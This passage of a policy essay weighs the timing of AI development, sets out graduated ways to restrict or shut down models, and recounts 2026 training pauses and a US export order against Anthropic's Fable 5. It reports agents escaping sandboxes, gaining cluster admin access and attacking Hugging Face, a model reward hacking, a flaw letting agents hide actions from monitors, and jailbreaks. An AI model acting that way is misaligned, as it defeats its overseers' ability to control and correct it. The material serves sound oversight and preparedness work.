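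Without the test, the delay would only lose $1 billion. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies during those three months can't benefit from a later release. The argument for delay is therefore strongest when the delay is short, a test is already planned, and the release can't be undone.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

Bostrom makes the strongest case for moving fast to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and compares humanity to a patient who will die without risky surgery.

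In his simplest example, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33%. If they would gain two, it is under 5%. The huge tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years, a figure for which there is no direct evidence.

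Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. According to the table of delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the delay is more than nine years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in both cases, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

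The eight-month delay depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom sets the rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year to match the 40 years that people have left. For 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. With the actual rate of about 0.78%, the same formula gives a delay of 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

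Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from testing the real system. Each test result would inform the decision to launch or keep working. He also says that an earlier or clumsier pause could push work into military programmes or less careful countries, or let better chips pile up, making progress more abrupt when the pause ends.

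The strongest reply also counts only people now alive. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die in a year from all causes. A one-year pause that reduced the risk by one point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. People who have waited too long can also still speed up, but they could not recover from extinction.

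Whether to delay depends mainly on how much the delay would reduce risk. If a year's pause lowers the risk by a full percentage point, caution is clearly the better choice. If it lowers the risk very little, or drives the work somewhere worse, the case for speed is much stronger. That case is weak for a decision about one model, though, since few cures depend on having that particular model six weeks sooner.

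The acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. Binder (2021) found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A company's willingness to share the danger therefore does not prove that the danger is acceptable to everyone else.

### Extreme losses and tiny probabilities

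So far L has been a single number, but a disaster could be ten or a hundred times larger than expected. The economist Martin Weitzman, who studied climate change, showed that extreme outcomes can account for most of the average loss even though nobody has data about them.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, which contributes $10 billion to the average loss. If a loss ten times larger is half as likely, it contributes $50 billion, and one ten times larger again, at half that probability, contributes $250 billion. The worst case then makes up most of the average. If each tenfold larger loss is instead one-twentieth as likely, the contributions are $10 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion, and the worst case contributes the least. Officials usually can't tell which pattern they face. Under some assumptions, Weitzman's average loss has no limit, which would seem to justify paying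 any price to avoid the risk.

Counting only people now alive limits the value officials can place on preventing extinction. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. That is still so large that suspending a model at a cost of $2 billion, if it halved the risk, would be worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction was above one in 20 million. Nobody can distinguish that chance from one in 20 billion, so almost any frightening story would justify shutting down a model.

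Suspending a model to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe could also carry a tiny chance of allowing one, because the model might have helped stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. If officials have no idea which probability is larger, the calculation gives them no reason to act. They should ask for evidence, such as test results, of how the disaster would happen.

One method is to ignore any probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. This is simple, but a thousand releases that each carry a one-in-a-million risk together carry a risk of about one in a thousand. Officials should therefore apply the limit to a whole policy rather than to each release.

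The objection about tiny probabilities is weaker against taking AI risk seriously in general, because the median AI researcher in large surveys has put the danger at 5% or 10%, depending on the survey and the question. It is much stronger against restricting a particular model this week when nobody has seen it do anything dangerous.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where there is too little evidence to give even a rough range for p. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The article uses the principle to explain the open letter of March 2023. In that letter, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no noticeable pause followed.

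Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that if a possible serious harm is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid restrictions that might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. For example, blocking a medical AI model might lead to deaths. Sunstein accepts a narrower use of precaution when one outcome would be catastrophic, officials can't assign probabilities, and avoiding the catastrophe would require fairly small sacrifices.

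The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If suspending a model would cost $2 billion and definitely prevent a disaster, maximin favours suspending it, because the worst outcome of suspension is the $2 billion cost and the worst outcome of doing nothing is the disaster.

But most restrictions only make a disaster less likely. The worst outcome of the suspension is then the same disaster plus the $2 billion, so maximin, applied strictly, would reject even a measure that cut the risk by 99%. Maximin also gives a one-in-a-billion outcome as much weight as a likely one. It is safest for choosing between cheap, reversible measures when the danger is plausible and one of the measures reliably prevents it.

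### Future people, consent and fairness

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If officials added 80 billion future people to the 8 billion now alive, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.075 percentage points to about 0.007. Some philosophers use far larger numbers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That would require at least 10 million billion future lives to be at stake.

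Numbers like these would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument with that consequence, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's 15.8% gives no weight to future generations. It rose to 29.5% when he included as many future people as are alive now.

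Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if AI halves the death rate and society gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. This result depends on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. If people can have the same technology ten years later with less risk, nearly all future generations still get the longer lives, so counting them becomes a strong reason to wait.

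A calculation of life expectancy also can't establish what people have consented to, as Häggström points out. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, though he doesn't cite a survey.

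Officials cannot hold a global vote within a week, but consent matters more when a decision cannot be undone. A government that wrongly suspends a model for two weeks can apologise and compensate users, whereas a developer that publishes dangerous weights makes an irreversible decision for people in every country.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his formula could use the expected fraction of people who die instead of the chance that everyone dies. Killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live 1,400 years would then count as worthwhile, which almost everyone would reject. Any calculation that only adds up lives or years, including the action threshold, has this weakness.

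Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours faster AI development, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. This assumes that they would receive the benefits. An official can check this for a single model by asking who uses it and what they would lose without it. A $2 billion cost spread over large software companies does less harm than the same cost to hospitals that have no replacement for the model. Officials should also give every life the same value, because valuing lives by what people can pay to avoid a risk would count poorer people for less.

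### A procedure for one day

An official can combine these methods in about eight hours, with help from a few testers and an economist.

1. Spend half an hour defining the choice. Write down which model is involved, what the restriction would be, when it would expire, and at least one milder alternative.
2. Spend two hours on p. Ask at least two experts who have not compared notes. Have each estimate the chance that the model is dangerous, the chance that it is involved in an attack or accident before repairs are ready, and the chance that other defences fail. Multiply the three and record a low, middle and high figure.
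3. Spend an hour on L. Estimate a moderate loss, a severe one and the worst credible one, valuing each life at $10 million.
4. Spend two hours on e and C. Ask the testers whether other available models can do the same thing, and ask the main users what a suspension would cost them. Note any deaths that the restriction might cause.
5. Spend half an hour on the arithmetic. Calculate the threshold for each measure, then repeat it with the low and high figures. Check whether the stronger measure averts enough extra harm to justify its extra cost.
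6. Spend an hour deciding. If the answer is the same for all plausible figures, follow it. If it varies, and the harm would be irreversible but the restriction is easy to lift, restrict the model briefly and order the test most likely to settle the matter. If the restriction would do lasting damage itself, choose a milder one. If only the worst case justifies acting, insist on evidence of how it would happen.
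7. Spend an hour writing one page. Include the ranges, who would bear the costs, the best argument against the decision, the expiry date, and the test results that would end or extend the restriction.

For the flagged model in the earlier example, p was between 0.28% and 1.4%. If a $2 billion suspension would avert half of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth its cost when p is above 0.4%, as it is in most of that range. If the suspension would avert only a tenth of the loss because attackers can easily use other models, p would have to be above 2%, which is higher than the entire range. The official should therefore have the testers try the same attack on the other models instead of continuing to argue about p. If $2 billion is the cost of a four-week suspension, suspending the model for one week during these tests would cost about $500 million.

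## Ways to restrict or stop a model, from mildest to strongest

A frontier model's weights are a very large file, and a developer usually runs many copies of it at once, often in several data centres, so no single switch turns the model off. To stop it completely, the developer has to end every running copy, prevent anyone from starting new ones, and control every stored copy of the file.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early plan for restricting or stopping a model, based on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. They wanted developers to be able to restrict a released model for some users or some abilities, instead of having to choose between leaving it alone and switching it off. In this graduated response, developers use the mildest measure that meets the danger and move to a stronger one only if it fails. If a thief is already copying the weights,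 though, even the mildest adequate measure may be very strong.

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Measure | Who carries it out | How fast it works | What users lose | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Developer | Minutes, once it knows which accounts | Access, for blocked users only | Yes |
| Limit users or requests | Developer | Minutes to hours | Speed or access, except for approved users | Yes |
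| Disable one capability | Developer | Minutes for a tool such as web browsing; days or weeks for a new filter | Legitimate work that needs the capability | Yes |
| Cut computing power | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Some or all of the service | Yes, but unsaved work is gone |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer | Minutes to hours, if the old model is ready to run | Quality; some products may break | Yes |
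| End service | Developer and any other company hosting the model | Minutes to hours | Everything that depends on the model and has no backup | Yes, but some customers may not return |
| Stop internal deployment | Developer | Minutes to hours | Nothing for customers; staff lose a tool | Yes |
| Halt training | Developer | Seconds to minutes | Nothing at first; later models arrive later | Yes, from the last saved copy |
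| Secure or delete the weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Hours to lock the main copy; days to find the others | The model itself | Locking, yes; deletion, no |

The later measures give more complete control of the model, but they don't always harm customers more. Halting a training run has no immediate effect on customers, whereas ending a popular service could disrupt thousands of businesses.

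### Restricting users and abilities

Blocking an account is easy when the developer knows who is behind it, but harder when an attacker uses an app that another company built on the model. The developer may see only the app's account, and blocking that would cut off all the app's users. A banned attacker can also open a new account, and he now knows he has been noticed. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder for a while to learn what he wants, but that would be reckless if he were close to getting help with a weapon.

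Limiting the number of requests slows attacks that need a lot of them. If an attack takes 10,000 requests, a limit of 100 an hour per account stretches it to more than four days. An attacker with 50 accounts could still finish in two hours. The limit also does almost nothing against someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. An allowlist, which admits only approved users, is stronger because a new account gets no access.

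O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises its hourly usage limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some people use the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and needs several months to put better controls in place. The example shows that a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

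The developer can also disable one capability by taking away a tool, stopping customers from retraining the model, or filtering its answers. Taking away a tool is usually more reliable than filtering, because a filter has to recognise each dangerous answer. Training a model to refuse is weaker still, because the skill remains and a jailbreak may bring it out. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden cyber requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which still left about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

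OpenAI therefore added filters and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### Taking a released model out of service

A cloud provider can cut off a model's computing power without the developer's help. This matters most when the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its systems. But if a customer is running a copy of an open-weight model, the provider may not know which of the customer's programs is running the model, and may have to suspend the whole account.

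Returning to an earlier model does less damage. Suppose somebody uses a new model to design a dangerous pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only safety-critical customers keep the new model and moving everyone else to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. If the older model has the same weakness, this won't work, and the developer may have to withdraw several versions.

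Ending the service altogether used to be fairly easy. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent abusive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists that made up facts, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model. Withdrawing a model that has been on sale for six months is much harder, because some customers may have no other way to do the same work.

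Keeping access open for a few trusted customers can also go wrong. In another hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a second company's filters. The second company considers letting its approved customers keep access, but shuts everyone out because it decides the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack.

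### Stopping work inside the company

To stop internal deployment, a company has to withdraw employees' access, find any agents still working in the background, and avoid restarting too soon. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's tests overloaded an internal service on 4 July, a week before they attacked Hugging Face. Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had got back onto the internet.

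Another team had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem did not realise how significant it was and treated it as a fault in one service. If they had kept the tests off until they understood what the agents were doing, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

Halting a training run is simpler because the computers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. The company can resume from the latest checkpoint, or from an earlier one if the model has since learned something bad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February, when staff saw signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task properly) in a model called Mythos Preview. Among other things, the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Staff noticed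 the problem early, so Anthropic lost only three days of training when it changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A quarantine keeps the file but stops people from running it in the ordinary way. Deletion is more final and destroys evidence. A month after disclosing its own models' break-ins, Anthropic was still rerunning the models in altered test environments and examining their internal workings to find out why they had done it. Investigators could not do this with a deleted model. So it is usually better to quarantine the weights first and delete them only if the risk of theft outweighs what people could still learn from them. Deleting a model also requires finding its backups and checkpoints.

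### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic used several of these measures on their own models in 2026. Most public information about that summer's pauses comes from the companies, mainly Anthropic's August post and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on the September pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the restart.

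| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Terms for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests, under stricter controls | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, tighter network limits and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own; higher-risk training tasks | Lower-risk training | "Several weeks" for the training tasks | A monitor that detects escape attempts; safety practices for outside testers |
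| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, tests and internal use with tools, for its most capable models | Apparently, service to customers | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no live internet access in training |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Work on other models | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards; no published date |

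The pauses show that a large developer can stop much of its most advanced work within days and restart it without lasting damage to the business. OpenAI handled the first hours after the July discovery sensibly. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, and then checked each kind of work separately. When it moved its Astra work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety research, which the pause would otherwise have set back too.

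But OpenAI reported that pausing brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which made it riskier for either to delay a release while the other carried on.

The conditions for restarting were the weakest part. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under its new security requirements, and 23 days later a model in training got onto the internet. During the September pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. These attacks were a much better test than a checklist, and they showed that the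 August repairs had left serious gaps.

Outsiders had little say in whether the repairs were good enough. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

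OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep the models off the live internet until better safeguards justify more access, but it hasn't described those safeguards. A useful condition for more access would specify a test, a passing score and an outside body to run the test.

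Anthropic's training pause became public only when it was mostly over. On 19 August, Axios described the company as insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks and had already resumed most of it. It was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause had begun by 10 August. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a company can pause some training without slowing down overall, but outsiders could not have inferred the pause from the Axios report.

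With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI instead held back a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal safety tests. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI still listed the model as held back, and said that every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it doesn't prevent an accident inside the company, and in this case it didn't delay GPT-6.2 Astra for long.

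### What a shutdown cannot reach

None of these measures works on copied or published weights, so O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to models whose developers still control access. Cloud providers can remove copies they find on their own machines, but not copies on privately owned hardware.

A model can be hard to stop even when nobody has stolen it. If three cloud companies host it, and two can shut it down in ten minutes but the third takes three hours because nobody answers the phone, an attacker can keep using it for three hours. Some business partners may hold the weights themselves, and then the developer can only ask them to stop. Before any emergency, the developer should have a current list of everyone who can run the model and a contract that obliges each of them to stop on request.

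Officials also can't order a company to stop using a model they don't know about. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, but a White House official said it had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

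A model that is out of human control could prevent a shutdown more directly. In the days before OpenAI noticed its agents in July, they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. An agent with that access might be able to create new accounts, switch off monitoring or start copies of itself, although OpenAI has not reported that these agents tried to prevent a shutdown. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Gruetzemacher (2026) adds that very little research covers what to do after that point.

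After a successful shutdown, passwords that an agent stole still work, and a program it installed on another company's server may keep running. Staff have to cancel the passwords, search the affected machines and warn their owners, or somebody else may use what the agent left behind.

### Preparing to stop a model

A developer should have a named person on call who can stop a model without asking permission, and a deputy in case that person is unreachable. OpenAI's September incident shows why this matters more than a slightly faster alarm. The company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the training run continued for more than two hours.

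O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord, which any worker on Toyota's production line could pull to stop it. Amazon adapted the idea by letting customer service staff withdraw a defective product from sale. An AI developer could let any member of its safety, security or research teams stop a training run, but require two senior people to approve the restart. Some stops would be unnecessary, but losing a few hours of training would do much less harm than another break-in.

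Some stops should be automatic because a person may be too slow to act. Someone stealing a model's weights, for example, needs only one complete copy. Automatic stops suit training and testing best, since a false alarm there mostly wastes time and money. For a service that hospitals rely on, it is usually safer to block the dangerous request automatically and have a person decide whether to shut down the service.

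OpenAI has tested its new monitors on recorded activity from the July attack. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from that same attack. A new model may misbehave in ways the monitors have never encountered.

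A shutdown drill should differ from the last incident. It could start with an unfamiliar alert at three in the morning, when the usual decision-maker can't be reached. Staff would find and stop every running copy of a test model, cancel the passwords the model could use, and check whether an ordinary employee could start it again. They should time each step and repeat the drill whenever the company adds a cloud provider or reorganises its teams.

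Customers need to prepare too, especially those that run essential services. Their fallback could be an earlier model, a different company's model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a fallback plan and to protect a developer that has to cut off service in an emergency. A different company's model is a poor fallback if it has the same weakness or runs in the same data centre.

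A fallback also needs enough capacity. If an AI system sorts 600 emergency calls an hour and the staff can sort 60, the service must decide in advance which tenth of the calls staff will handle first. It can test the plan by switching off the AI for an hour on a quiet morning. In some cases no fallback is good enough, and people should not depend on a model at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

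Governments have more left to do to prepare for an emergency. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommended regular exercises for developers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* records that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in April 2025 for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis called Robot Insurgency.

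Exercises like that can show what officials would choose to do, but not whether a company could carry out their decision. A joint drill should therefore include the developer and its cloud providers and end with them actually switching off a test model.

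## Ordering a stop by law: existing powers, new proposals and the Fable 5 case

In most of the emergencies of 2026, developers restricted their own models. An emergency order, a binding instruction that takes effect before a full hearing, is for cases where the developer refuses or officials think they can't wait for it to agree. The US government first took a frontier model offline this way in June 2026. Congress had passed no law for that purpose, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports.

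### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, the system passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

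On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times published its account as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. By late that evening, the company had disabled both models for every customer.

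CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). A payment card doesn't prove a user's nationality.

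Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose an American company has built a code-checking program on Fable 5, and three of the 500 engineers who use it are Canadian. Anthropic sees requests from the company's account but can't tell which come from the Canadians. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that the rule could also cover automated systems that pass a foreign employee's requests to the model. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic faced a possible criminal penalty and had no time to check millions of users, so its safest choice was to shut everyone out.

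The government and the company disagreed about the danger. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

Anthropic described something much smaller, a method that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none found a universal jailbreak, meaning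 one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Two days after the letter, an unnamed senior official gave another explanation, reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability and said it had damaged the government's trust. Outsiders can learn little from this complaint about what the model could do, because it concerns the company's conduct.

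Anthropic's account, if accurate, is good evidence that the demonstration was unimpressive. But the same method might still have found serious flaws, and GPT-5.5 might not have matched Fable 5 on harder code. Testers could have checked both within days by trying the method on difficult code and giving the same code to other models. If they did, Lutnick did not mention the results in his public statement when he lifted the controls.

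Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to the company. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to organisations that the government had approved. The less protected version was released first because the government knew who its users were. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

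Pledges from Anthropic accompanied the lifting of export controls on Fable 5. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) cites a second letter from Lutnick, also seen by Bloomberg, which said that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a promise to report malicious activity to the government, and describes the first pledge as a promise to "detect" risks, where Bloomberg quotes "deter". Neither account mentions a test that Anthropic had to pass, a deadline or a penalty for breaking these pledges.

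### How good an order it was

The order came quickly, three days after the release, and Anthropic carried it out within hours. The press accounts don't give the date when Amazon reported the jailbreak, so it is hard to tell how quickly officials responded to the danger. Lifting the controls took 18 days.

The order was poorly targeted, though. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, but not a British hospital's security team. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic shut out everybody.

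Officials could have chosen a narrower measure. Fable 5 already passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so they could have told Anthropic to do this for ten days with every request to look for flaws in code, while testers examined the jailbreak. Most users would have kept the new model for everything else. Under the actual order, they could still use Anthropic's other models, and few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order six months later would have done much more damage.

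The lack of reasons was probably the order's worst fault. A developer can't repair a weakness that nobody has described to it in writing, and other developers can't check whether their models have the same one. Withholding reasons also leads people to suspect the government's motives. In March the Pentagon had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract negotiation failed, and the company was suing over the move. None of the published accounts shows that this dispute led to the June order, but the government did little to rule it out. Officials could have kept the jailbreak technique secret and still stated what harm they feared, who had checked the evidence and what Anthropic had to do.

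The legal basis was doubtful too. According to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026), the department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations let it tell a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

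Those laws would fit model weights fairly well, since sending the file abroad is plainly an export. They fit a hosted model less well, because its weights never leave the provider's computers. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, the department generally did not treat using software on someone else's computer as exporting it. The government could reply that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, but the letter restricted the whole model, including its help with ordinary tasks such as recipes and tax forms.

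Challenging the order in court would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to sue federal agencies, although companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The controls ended before any court settled the question.

A short restriction while testers checked a credible warning might well have been reasonable, but a worldwide licensing rule with no end date or stated reasons was a poor way to impose one.

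The order also made informal government requests more powerful. While the controls were still in force, OpenAI agreed to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best model is likely to agree to a request. Courts can't easily review such a request because there is no order to challenge.

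### Other powers already in force

President Trump said in September that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Several older US statutes could help in an emergency, but each has a serious gap.

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign people or property, after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. This could work against a foreign developer's model. It would be hard to use against an American model that had escaped its American developer, and the act also protects the exchange of information, which an AI company would certainly point out.
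- The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies give priority to government orders and supply information about their industry. Congress wrote it to get things produced, so it is an awkward basis for stopping something.
- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities when war threatens. Congress had telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and it is far from clear that a data centre running an AI model would count.
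- The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court for an urgent order against an unfair or deceptive business practice. In a 2021 settlement it made a photo app company, Everalbum, delete models built from customers' pictures. But its lawyers would need to show a judge that the company was breaking consumer law, which a dangerous model does not necessarily do.

The government can therefore put a lot of pressure on AI companies, but it has no clear power to stop an American model immediately if its developer loses control of it.

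Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act specifically empowers the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale. The article doesn't set that condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate.

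The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can ask the EU's courts to suspend the measure.

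On paper, this power is a much better basis for an order than the June letter. But the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, and no recall under it is publicly known. It is not yet clear whether officials in Brussels could evaluate a model and issue a decision within a week. The power applies to models on the European market, so it probably would not cover one that a company in California was using only internally.

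Data protection authorities can move faster. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training and did not check its users' ages. A recent leak had also exposed some customers' conversations and payment details. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response to the order.

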